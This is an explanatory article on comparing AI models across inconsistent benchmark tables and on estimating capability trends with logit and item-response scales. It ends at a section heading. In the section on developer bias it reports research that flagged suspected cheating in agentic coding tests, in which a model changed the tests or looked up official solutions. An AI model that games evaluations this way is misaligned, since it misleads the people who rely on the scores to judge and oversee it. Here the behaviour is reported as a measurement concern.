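# How to compare AI model families that report different benchmarks, and draw performance trends across generations

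## Why can't the published scores of rival models simply be lined up?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which AI developers use to show how capable their models are. When a company such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI releases a frontier model (one among the most capable of its time), the announcement usually includes a table of benchmark scores, mostly percentages, for the new model and a few competitors. These tables are a poor guide to which company is ahead or how fast the technology is improving, because each developer chooses its own tests and changes them from one release to the next. As a result, most pairs of models have few tests in common, and hardly any test stays in use for many generations. Researchers have responded with statistical methods, many of them borrowed from school testing, where examiners also need to compare pupils who sat different exams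 in different years.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on November 9. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has 40 rows and the one in Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, covers 14 benchmarks, but only three tests appear in both tables in the same version. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Fable 5.2 scored 51.4% and GPT-6 Astra 41.4%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, they scored 74.2% and 57.2% with tools. On Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a test of scientific research tasks done on a computer, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 64.6% according to OpenAI and 68.1% according to Anthropic.

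A reader can infer that Fable 5.2 did better on these three tests. Anthropic's table also includes OpenAI scores on eight other tests. Anthropic leads on those too, but on one of them, a cybersecurity test, the two companies' models worked on different tasks. Readers can't tell how Fable 5.2 would do on the other 37 rows of OpenAI's table. GPT-6 Astra was also two months old by then, so the comparison is slightly unfair.

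Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on November 17. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), OpenAI announced a new high on Terminal-Bench-Science, 9 percentage points above GPT-6 Astra. That gain alone doesn't show whether the new model beats Fable 5.2, because the answer depends on whose GPT-6 Astra score it is added to. Adding it to OpenAI's September figure gives 73.6%, a point behind Fable 5.2, while adding it to Anthropic's figure gives 77.1%, comfortably ahead. Outside testing settled the question in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), where GPT-6.2 Astra leads on Terminal-Bench-Science and Fable 5.2 ranks first overall.

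### What a score is a score of

A model family is a series of successive models from one developer or product line, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini. Model names within a family can be misleading. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and that Fable has strong ones for cybersecurity and biology. In Anthropic's table, the cybersecurity and protein design scores in the Fable 5.2 column come from Mythos 5.2, and one score in the GPT-6 Astra column comes from a separate model, GPT-6 Cyber.

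A published benchmark score depends on the harness and the effort setting as well as the model. The harness is the software, prompts and tools through which the model runs. For the coding benchmark FrontierCode, for instance, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a message telling it to avoid creating excessive test files and to follow the conventions of the code it was working on. The effort setting, which most current models have, controls how much computation a model may use to reason before it answers. OpenAI reports each model's best score at any effort. Anthropic reports scores at the highest available effort unless it notes otherwise, as it does in its FrontierCode 2.0 row, where Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is at medium effort.

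A benchmark can also become saturated, meaning that the best models score so high that the test no longer separates them. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult questions in chemistry, physics and biology, is close to this point. All six models in OpenAI's table score between 92.6% and 96.0% on it, while the five that also have Terminal-Bench-Science scores range from 21.4% to 64.6% on that test.

The other is contamination, which means that a model saw the test's contents during training and may be recalling answers it could not have worked out. OpenAI worried about this with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, because a model might have read about the older flaws. So the company built a second version from flaws of the previous three months. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original and 39.0% on the new version, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6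 Sol, scored 78.5% and 5.5%. The new tasks may be harder, so the drop does not measure contamination. But a reader with only the original scores would see a perfect score for Astra and a gap of 21.5 points between the models, compared with 33.5 points on the new version.

### The score matrix

Statistical work on these tables starts by rearranging them into a score matrix, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Here is part of the matrix made by merging the two companies' tables, using Anthropic's figure wherever they disagree. FrontierSWE v2 and Terminal-Bench 4.0 are both coding benchmarks.

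| | AutomationBench | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | FrontierSWE v2 | Humanity's Last Exam (tools) | GPQA Diamond | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 51.4% | 74.6% | 69.9% | 74.2% | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.4% | 52.6% | 56.3% | 65.6% | 93.7% | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.4% | 68.1% | 65.5% | 57.2% | 96.0% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 53.9% | 64.8% | 61.2% | – | – | – |
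| Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | – | – | – | 95.3% | 19.1% |

Averaging whatever scores each model has mixes up how good the model is with how easy its tests were. By that method, GPT-6 Astra gets 64.4% and Gemini 4 Carbon 60.0%, so OpenAI appears to be ahead. On the three tests that both models took, Gemini 4 Carbon still averages 60.0%, but GPT-6 Astra drops to 58.3%. Its apparent lead came mostly from GPQA Diamond, a nearly saturated test on which almost every model scores high and for which Gemini 4 Carbon has no score.

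Restricting every comparison to shared tests avoids that error, but it soon runs out of data. Fable 5.2 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have no test in common across the two tables. The merged matrix of nine models and 51 tests has scores in only 203 of its 459 cells, even though these are leading models from three companies, released close together, in unusually long tables. The blanks also follow a pattern. In OpenAI's own table, GPT-6 Astra has a score in all 40 rows and Gemini 3.8 Flash in only eight. Still, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 each share tests with both Fable 5.2 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and most methods of comparing models with no shared tests rely on such indirect links.

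Percentages cause a further difficulty even where the cells are full. Going from 50% to 53% on a test is a small step. Going from 96% to 99% removes three quarters of the remaining errors. Statisticians therefore often convert a score *p* into its logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of success:

logit(*p*) = ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) )

At 50%, a model succeeds as often as it fails, so the odds are 1 and the logit is 0. At 73%, it succeeds about 2.7 times for every failure, and the logit is about 1. At 88%, the odds are about 7.3 and the logit is about 2. The scale is symmetrical, so 27% is about −1 and 12% is about −2. Each one-logit step multiplies the odds by about 2.7, but the step from 0 to 1 covers 23 percentage points and the step from 1 to 2 covers only 15.

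On this scale, the 3.4 points between the lowest and highest GPQA Diamond scores amount to 0.65 logits. The 22 points that Anthropic gained on Terminal-Bench-Science between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 amount to 0.97, which is not that much more. But close to 100%, a few lucky answers or errors in the answer key can move the logit a long way, and a perfect score like GPT-6 Astra's on ExploitBench has no finite logit. The logit scale puts score differences in better proportion, but it cannot recover information that a saturated test no longer provides.

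### How little developers' choices overlap

The autumn's tables are typical. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) collected the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when announcing their 2025 releases. The researchers chose the developers by their standing in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models, and by their inclusion among the notable models of Stanford University's AI Index. Four are Chinese, and the rest are American or European. The researchers reviewed 139 releases by hand, and 112 of these highlighted at least one benchmark. After merging trivial variants of a test and counting different sizes of the same model as one release, they had 231 distinct benchmarks.

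Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were each used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release that year.

These percentages give every benchmark equal weight, so a test that one company mentioned once counts as much as the most popular one. There is a small core of commonly reported benchmarks. AIME 2025, which takes its problems from an American mathematics competition for school students, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements that the researchers analyzed, but the tenth most frequent benchmark appeared in only 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%. If developers picked their tests independently, two announcements drawn at random would both include AIME 2025 about 22% of the time and both include the tenth benchmark about 6% of the time. These estimates are rough, because developers repeat their own choices and react to each other's.

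The most popular benchmarks also differ between Western and Chinese developers. GPQA Diamond ranked first in popularity among Western developers and eighth among Chinese ones. MMMU, which combines text with images, ranked second and thirtieth, respectively. Comparisons that use only the popular tests will therefore be more reliable among Western models than between Western and Chinese models.

Even when developers report the same benchmark, they may describe it differently. LiveCodeBench tests programming, but Baack and colleagues found that developers presented it as a programming test in only 53.7% of the announcements that used it. Others listed it under reasoning or agent skills. A comparison of "coding" or "reasoning" based on the developers' own headings will therefore put the same test in different categories.

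The study covers one year, so it cannot show whether the overlap is shrinking or growing. It also leaves out model cards, the longer technical documents that developers publish alongside a release. That is sensible for studying what the public sees, but it somewhat overstates how many scores are missing for someone filling in a score matrix. Model cards often contain results that the announcement omits, so an analyst should search them before leaving a cell empty.

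### Why a cell is empty

Some cells are empty because the benchmark did not exist when the model came out. OpenAI's newer version of ExploitBench uses flaws from June to August 2026, so no model released that spring could have had a score on it at launch. Testers can fill the gap later by running the old model on the new test, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol, but only while somebody still has access to the old model.

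In other cases the test existed, but nobody ran it. Long tests cost money, and outsiders can't run some tests, such as the internal design and data science tasks in OpenAI's table. Safeguards can also leave gaps in the results. When Fable 5.2's safeguards flag a query, a less capable model may answer instead. Newsroom America reports that Fable 5.2's leaderboard results on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, leave out nine tasks for this reason.

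A score may also be missing because the developer ran the test and kept the result private. Baack and colleagues think announcements probably don't include every benchmark a developer ran internally.

All of these gaps look the same in print. Anthropic's table has a dash for both GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon on WANDR, a test of searching for information, and the dash doesn't show why the score is missing. The reason matters because gaps that come from dates and budgets mainly make comparisons less precise, but if developers tend to withhold their poor results, the published scores are biased upward, and collecting more of them does not correct the bias.

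### Two different tasks

Comparing rival models at one date and following progress over time require different data from the matrix. A comparison needs tests that several developers used at about the same time, even if everyone drops them a year later. To show a trend, tests or the links between them must last through several generations, though they can come from a single developer. Changes in how performance is measured complicate comparisons and can make trends unreliable. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 61.2 on version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index, the combined score that Artificial Analysis calculates from many benchmarks, and about 57 on version 5.

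A trend can be ambiguous even when no scores are missing and the tests stay the same. Three generations of Claude Fable have scores on all three benchmarks that the September and November tables share. The last two columns give the gain in logits from each generation to the next.

| | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Gain, 5 to 5.1 | Gain, 5.1 to 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 21.4% | 52.6% | 74.6% | 1.41 | 0.97 |
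| AutomationBench | 17.4% | 31.4% | 51.4% | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (tools) | 63.8% | 65.6% | 74.2% | 0.08 | 0.41 |

From one release to the next, the gains shrank on Terminal-Bench-Science and held roughly steady on AutomationBench, while on Humanity's Last Exam the second gain was about five times the first. An analyst who saw only one of these benchmarks would have confidently drawn a trend that the other two contradict.

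## Do two scores on the same benchmark measure the same thing?

OpenAI reports 64.6% for GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science, Anthropic reports 68.1%, and Artificial Analysis (2026), which ran the test for version 5 of its Intelligence Index, reports 63%. The test has 70 tasks, so each is worth about 1.4 points, and the highest and lowest scores are less than four tasks apart. Luck alone could produce that gap, and so could differences in how the three organizations ran the model, but we can't tell which from the published numbers. Anyone who fills in a score matrix will run into such disagreements, and needs to know how large they can get before reading much into a gap between rival models.

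### Harness, prompt and machine

The harness can greatly affect scores on agentic benchmarks, where a model uses tools to work through a task in many steps. For example, SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix 500 reported problems in open-source Python software. The research organization Epoch AI reports in *Why benchmarking is hard* that changing the harness moved GPT-5's score on this benchmark by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

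Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, give a similar example from SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding product. The six leading models all scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in the standard harness. An analyst who compared the Claude Code score for Opus with its rivals' standard scores would overstate its lead by 9.5 points. Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice of frontier model. This example makes their case look somewhat stronger than it is, because the six models were all near the top of the ranking, so their scores were bound to be close.

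A harness can also help one model and hurt another. In *AgentCompass*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran seven models through shared software. On SWE-bench Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 50.0% to 39.3% in one harness but lost by 41.8% to 45.7% in another. Subtracting a fixed number of points for the harness would not correct for this. Epoch AI recommends using a single standard harness to compare models, and the developers' own products to measure a model's best performance.

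Prompts usually matter less on simple question-and-answer tests. Epoch AI tested an open OpenAI model on GPQA Diamond with several prompts and levels of randomness. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs of a single set-up varied about as much. Prompts mattered more in mathematics. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that the Chinese model scored 5–10% lower without a prompt from its developer that mostly specifies the answer format.

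The computer running the test also affects the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested the same Claude model in the same harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, varying only the limits on memory and processing power. The model scored 6 points higher with no limits than with strict ones. Moderately looser limits mostly prevented crashes, while much looser ones let the model succeed with methods that needed a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.54 points. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0.

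### Effort, attempts and grading

The effort setting can affect a score more than all of this. In Artificial Analysis' tests, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the Intelligence Index at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, at about ten times the cost per task. The lower score is just below that of Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, at maximum effort, while the higher score was the best in the ranking at the time. "Maximum" effort also means different things for different models. At that setting, a task cost $10.04 with Opus 5.5 and $1.27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

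*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, cites a large evaluation in which higher effort lowered accuracy in most of the runs studied. Sometimes the effort setting is unknown because some harnesses adjust it themselves, as Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page explains.

Two scores on the same benchmark can also differ because they allow different numbers of attempts. Most papers on agents report pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves in a single try. Under pass@*k*, a task counts as solved if any of *k* tries succeeds, and under pass^*k* only if all of them do. If a model has a 60% chance of solving each task on any given try, its pass@1 is 60%, its pass@3 is 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94%, and its pass^3 is 0.6³ ≈ 22%. Real figures are closer together, because models almost always solve some tasks and almost never solve others.

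Benchmarks also differ in how they grade answers. SWE-bench counts a fix as correct if it passes the project's automatic tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed. Some newer benchmarks, such as FrontierCode 2.0, try to grade by the maintainers' standard, so two coding scores can be based on quite different definitions of success. When another AI model does the grading, the choice of grading model can also affect the score.

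Evaluators also sometimes leave tasks out. Epoch AI says on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it uses 484 of the 500 tasks because the rest don't run reliably on its machines. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These omissions probably have little effect on scores. Epoch AI calculates that dropping the 16 tasks it leaves out would change GPT-5 mini's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%, and that the effect could not exceed 3.2 points for any model.

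### How much is luck?

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) cites earlier research for the rules of thumb that scores vary by 1 to 3 points from run to run and that a change of harness can shift them by more than 5. Run-to-run noise may be larger on agentic tests. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports on 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks by three models in two harnesses. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run chosen. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model's word choice as predictable as possible.

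If two equally good models each have a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs, the difference between single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.5 ≈ 2.1 points, so gaps of up to about 4 points will regularly occur by chance. Averaging four runs of each model halves the size of these gaps. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two coding models, follows this practice.

A score depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test, and repeating the run doesn't remove that luck. For a score *p* on *n* questions, the standard error from this luck is roughly √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or 2.5 points for a score of 85% on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions. Models that answer the same questions share some of this error, so the gap between them is more certain than their separate errors suggest. Even so, neighbouring ranks often mean little. *Terminal-Bench leaderboard rankings*,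 an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that 24 of the 25 gaps between neighbours on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard were too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic advises scepticism about any lead below 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and matched.

### Do developers score their own models too high?

Developers choose their own test set-ups and have an interest in good results. Epoch AI checked for exaggeration by comparing published GPQA Diamond scores with scores from its own runs, using the best model it had tested from each of eight developers.

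| Model | Published score | Independent score | Difference | Standard error of independent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
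| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic exaggeration is rare. But with standard errors this large, a developer would have had to add about 4 to 6 points to be caught. Pooling the models gives a sharper test. Mistral's published figure doesn't belong in it, because it came from a third party. Six of the other seven differences are positive, and they sum to 8.0 points:

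mean difference = 8.0 / 7 ≈ 1.1 points

standard error = √(2.2² + 3.2² + 3.2² + 2.8² + 2.0² + 2.6² + 2.7²) / 7 ≈ 1.0 point

The mean is about 1.1 standard errors above zero, so the pooled result isn't significant either. But its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.9 to 3.1 points. If developers overstated their scores by 2 points on average, a study of this size would miss it about half the time, and it would miss a 1-point overstatement about five times in six. For comparison, the best and worst of the six models in OpenAI's September table were only 3.4 points apart on this test.

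The standard error is rough. Including the noise in the developers' own runs would widen the interval. But both sides used the same 198 questions, so some of the error already counted should cancel out.

Scores from outside evaluators also aren't fully independent of the developer's. Epoch AI says evaluators of open models often have to experiment with outside hosting services until they can replicate known scores. CAISI reproduced GLM-5.2's published GPQA score to check that its own set-up worked. These checks are sensible, but an evaluator who looks for bugs whenever a score comes out too low will tend to agree with the developer.

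GPQA Diamond is also an easy case, since a multiple-choice test involves few choices about tools or harness. Official and independent scores differ much more on agentic benchmarks, and the independent score can be higher or lower. Chen and colleagues, averaging three runs, measured Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.7 points below its official score on DeepSearchQA, a web research test, and GLM-5.2 at 15.0 points above its official score on SWE-bench Pro. Cheating may have inflated the GLM-5.2 score. In a different harness, Chen and colleagues flagged suspected cheating, such as changing the tests or looking up the official solution, in 39% of GLM-5.2's successes on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 10% of Opus 4.8's.

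These results show that a single agentic score can be off by 10 points or more if the reader assumes a different set-up, but they don't establish a general bias among developers. Even accurate scores can give a flattering picture overall. CAISI (2026) reproduced DeepSeek V4 Pro's GPQA score, but found the model about eight months behind the frontier on CAISI's own set of tests, compared with about two months on the developer's choice of tests.

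### Rules for filling in the matrix

Analysts should decide how to handle conflicting scores before they see how their choice affects the results. Otherwise, even in good faith, they can easily choose the figures that support what they expected. Zeng and Papailiopoulos published their rules for the score matrix they compiled in May 2026 to develop BenchPress, a method of predicting missing scores.

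When sources disagree, the paper uses the release announcement first, followed by the system card (a document on the model's testing and safety), the technical report, the model's page on the sharing site Hugging Face and, last, independent leaderboards. If sources of the same type disagree, it uses the newest. This settles nearly every conflict mechanically and favours scores from the developer, who best knows how to run the model. But it also lets any exaggeration by the developer into the matrix, and uses a leaderboard only when the developer has published nothing. It is hard to tell how much of the matrix this affects, because the paper gives the share of scores from outside the model's developer as roughly half in one place and about a fifth in another.

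The tie-break can also affect the comparison. If both companies' tables count as release announcements, GPT-6 Astra's score on Terminal-Bench-Science becomes the 68.1% in Anthropic's table, and Fable 5.2's lead shrinks from 10 points to 6.5. Newer scores may correct old mistakes, but they may also come from a new harness. When Epoch AI upgraded its SWE-bench Verified harness in February 2026 and reran key models, their scores rose significantly.

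It is better to compare rival models using scores from the same evaluator where possible, because any bias that affects both models equally then cancels out. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, for instance, sets common prompts and error handling for all models and fixes the number of repeats for each test. However, no independent evaluator runs every benchmark that developers report.

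The BenchPress matrix also has only one setting per model, usually the one the developer features most prominently. This prevents a model with five effort settings from counting five times, and stops the predictor from copying one setting's scores to another. But it discards the difference between Opus 5.5 at 35 and at 58, which a buyer with a limited budget would want to know. The matrix also compares models at very different costs.

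Zeng and Papailiopoulos give each family of benchmarks one column in their matrix of scores. They may fill a gap in that column with a score from a variant on the same scale, but they exclude variants on a different scale. Merging variants fills more cells and avoids counting one skill several times, but variants can differ greatly in difficulty. Both versions of ExploitBench use percentages, yet GPT-6 Astra's scores on them are 61 points apart, so substituting one for the other would introduce a large error. Deciding which tests belong to the same family also takes judgement. For example, the final matrix has separate columns for Terminal-Bench 1.0 and 2.0, and for the mathematics test MATH and its 500-question version.

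Finally, they drop models with fewer than 15 scores and benchmarks with fewer than eight. This cuts the merged table from 181 models and 304 benchmarks to 84 models and 133 benchmarks, and raises the share of filled cells from 7.6% to 23.3%. An analyst drawing a trend should check when the dropped models were released.

Whatever rules are used to choose between scores, it helps to keep the rejected ones. The matrix's record for GPT-5.2 on the mathematics test AIME 2025 gives 100%, from OpenAI's announcement, and also lists the 99% from the model card. The one-point difference matters to an analyst using logits, because 100% has no finite logit. By August 2026 the matrix held 8,713 chosen scores and 2,756 alternatives.

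### Shared records of results

Much of this work would be easier if evaluators recorded their results in the same way. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard file format that records who ran the test, whether they were the model's developer or a third party, how they accessed the model, which settings they used and what the score means. The project also provides software that converts results from three common evaluation programs to this format. By May 2026, its public database had more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

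Unlike the BenchPress matrix, the database keeps conflicting scores, so analysts must apply their own rules for choosing between them or removing duplicates. For example, evaluators have reported both 63.7 and 48.8 for Meta's older LLaMA 65B model on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, because they used different harnesses.

The format can't fill in information that nobody recorded. On average across the database's 31 result formats, only 23% of records give the temperature and 27% name the service or software that ran the model. When every result is counted equally, 98% don't name the service or software.

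Answer-by-answer records can reveal problems that aren't visible in an average score. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks and compared the results with official ones. On one benchmark, the official records contained a model's blank answers, which had been scored as zero, whereas the rerun produced text. On another, a change in the data-processing software had altered the order of the rows, so the two runs used different examples even though they followed the same procedure.

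Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-bench Verified* page lists the results of 134 systems on each of the 500 tasks. If a developer ran only 477 tasks and says which ones, an analyst can use these results to recalculate every other system's score on the same 477.

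## How can models that never took the same test be put on one scale?

Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have no benchmark in common in the autumn 2026 tables, but GPT-6 Astra shares tests with both. An analyst can use Astra's scores to estimate roughly how much harder one set of tests was than the other, and then place all three models on one scale. This method needs only published scores, but it relies on assumptions that an analyst cannot fully check with those scores.

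### A chain of shared tests

Suppose there are three models, P, Q and R, and two tests, X and Y. Model capability and test difficulty are measured on the same scale, and a model scores 50% on a test when the two are equal. Each point of capability above the difficulty adds 0.1 to the logit of the score, and each point below it subtracts 0.1. This 0.1 is the slope, and for now it is the same for both tests. Test X has a difficulty of 140.

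| | Test X | Test Y |
|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | – |
| Q | 73% | 27% |
| R | – | 50% |

P scored 50% on X, so its capability equals X's difficulty, 140. Q scored 73% on X, a logit of about 1. At 0.1 logits per point, that puts Q 10 points above X, at 150. Q scored 27% on Y, a logit of about −1, so Y's difficulty is 10 points above Q, at 160. R scored 50% on Y, so R is also at 160. R is therefore 20 points more capable than P, although they never took the same test. Anyone with access to the models can check this by testing whether R scores about 88% on X and P about 12% on Y.

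This scale depends on Q having taken both X and Y. If nobody had run Q on Y, a difficulty of 130 for Y would fit the scores as well as 190, and R's place on the scale would shift with it. Adding a hundred more models wouldn't help if each took only X or only Y.

Even with Q, the errors add up along the chain. If each of the four scores has a standard error of 3 percentage points, that is worth about 1.2 points on the capability scale for the two scores at 50%, and 1.5 points for those at 73% and 27%. Independent errors combine as squares:

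standard error of R − P = √(1.2² + 1.5² + 1.5² + 1.2²) ≈ 2.7 points

The gap between P and Q, which share a test, has a standard error of only 1.9. If four models like Q connected the tests, their errors would partly average out, and the standard error of R − P would fall to about 2.0.

One unreliable score can distort every placement that depends on it. If Q had scored 2% on Y, Y would be 39 points above Q, but if Q had scored 5%, Y would be only 29 points above. An error of 3 percentage points in Q's score would then move R by about 10 points. Differences in set-up can also shift the results. If a better harness had raised Q's score on Y from 27% to 37%, Y and R would both be placed about 5 points lower, even though R itself had not changed.

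Weak links of this kind occur in real data. In the scores Epoch AI published from an older version of its index, only five models have results on both GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and OTIS Mock AIME, a much harder competition-style test. They scored between 82% and 92% on GSM8K and between 1% and 7% on OTIS Mock AIME, near the ceiling of one test and the floor of the other. A connection through these five models alone would be very unreliable, but the index has many other benchmarks that also connect the two tests.

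The example also assumed that the slopes were known. If Y's slope were 0.2, Q's 27% would put Y only 5 points above Q, and R would be at 155. Q's score alone can't show which slope is right. A second connecting model with a capability of 160 could, because it would score 50% on Y with the lower slope and 73% with the higher one. An analyst therefore needs several connecting models of different strengths to link two tests properly.

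### The formula

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solve for all the links in a large score matrix at once, using this formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability. D is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model should score 50%. The slope, α, determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. Each model has its own C, and each benchmark has its own D and α. The logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), turns a logit back into a score between 0 and 1. Taking the logit of both sides gives logit(score) = α(C − D), which is the rule from the worked example.

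The formula comes from item response theory (IRT), a set of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and the difficulty of tests together. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a plain-language summary of the paper, compares it to chess, where puzzles have ratings just as players do. IRT normally uses right and wrong answers to individual questions, but Ho and colleagues use each benchmark's overall score because many benchmarks have no published results for each question.

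The researchers had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is about seven scores per model and covers 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own runs, and others from outside sources that often used different harnesses for different models. The researchers left out every model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. When they loosened this rule, most capability estimates hardly changed, but more models got implausibly high or low estimates. The formula doesn't use release dates or computing power, so any rise in capability over time comes from the scores.

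To fit the formula, a computer starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them all together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. This takes a few seconds. There are 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes. The analyst can choose two of these values freely, so the fit estimates the other 253 from 1,324 scores. That is about five scores per unknown, spread unevenly.

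Google DeepMind funded the research and employs two of the paper's authors, and its Gemini models appear in the resulting ranking. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index that grew out of the paper is an independent product. Its code is public, so outsiders can rerun it.

### Shift, stretch and anchors

The predicted scores depend only on α(C − D), so an analyst can fix two of the numbers freely. Adding 1,000 to every capability and difficulty leaves each gap C − D the same. Doubling all capabilities and difficulties while halving all slopes also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. In the worked example, P, Q and R could also be at 0, 1 and 2, with a slope of 1.

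An anchor removes this freedom by fixing the value of a model or test. Ho and colleagues used WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, and set its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81, GPT-4.5 2.09 and GPT-5 at high effort 2.65. Using other benchmarks as anchors changed the estimates very little.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the single capability scale that Epoch AI maintains, uses two models as anchors instead, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Converting the paper's values is like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit:

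ECI ≈ 130 + 20 × (C − 1.81) / (2.65 − 1.81)

This gives 125.0 for GPT-4 and 136.7 for GPT-4.5. A 2026 table from Epoch AI lists them at 126.2 and 137.6, so the two scales agree well despite a year of new data and a different fitting method. The conversion also shows why it makes no sense to call GPT-5 "15% more capable" than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the same calculation on the paper's scale would give 46%.

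Other papers fix their scales differently. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), which applies a similar formula to results from Artificial Analysis, sets GPT-4o to 0 and the standard deviation across models with a known price to 1. The drawback is that the unit changes whenever models join or leave that group. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) uses the questions to fix its scale. It first fits all models and questions together, then holds the questions' values fixed and re-estimates each model's capability from the harder questions only. This keeps models from different half-years on one scale.

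### How well does one number fit the scores?

On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula accounts for 71% of the variation in scores on average (an R² of 0.71), and on those with more than 40, it accounts for 81%. Across all benchmarks together, Ho and colleagues report 86%, but this figure is a little inflated because much of the variation is between easy and hard tests. The mean squared error is 0.0098, so a typical prediction is off by about 10 percentage points.

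A miss of that size matters to someone choosing a model for a particular job, because models can have different strengths that a single score doesn't show. In the older data from Epoch AI, Grok 3 and one setting of Claude Sonnet 4.5 have the same ECI, 138.07, but Grok 3 scored 56% on OTIS Mock AIME and Claude scored 36%.

The estimates don't depend heavily on any one benchmark. Ho and colleagues dropped random sets of benchmarks 100 times and refitted the scale to the rest. The median estimate of yearly progress at the frontier was 0.54 units, compared with 0.55 with all the data, and 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. But dropping benchmarks at random can't reveal a bias that most of them share.

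The S-shaped curve is also an assumption, and the size of every gap on the scale depends on it. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that in theory a gain from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Ho and colleagues tried replacing the curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted about equally well. Going from 73% to 96% on a test represents the same gain in capability as going from 50% to 73% if the line is right, but more than twice as much if the S-curve is. We can't tell which is right from the scores, so it is safer to claim that one model is ahead of another than that one gap is twice as large as another.

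### The Bayesian version behind the ECI

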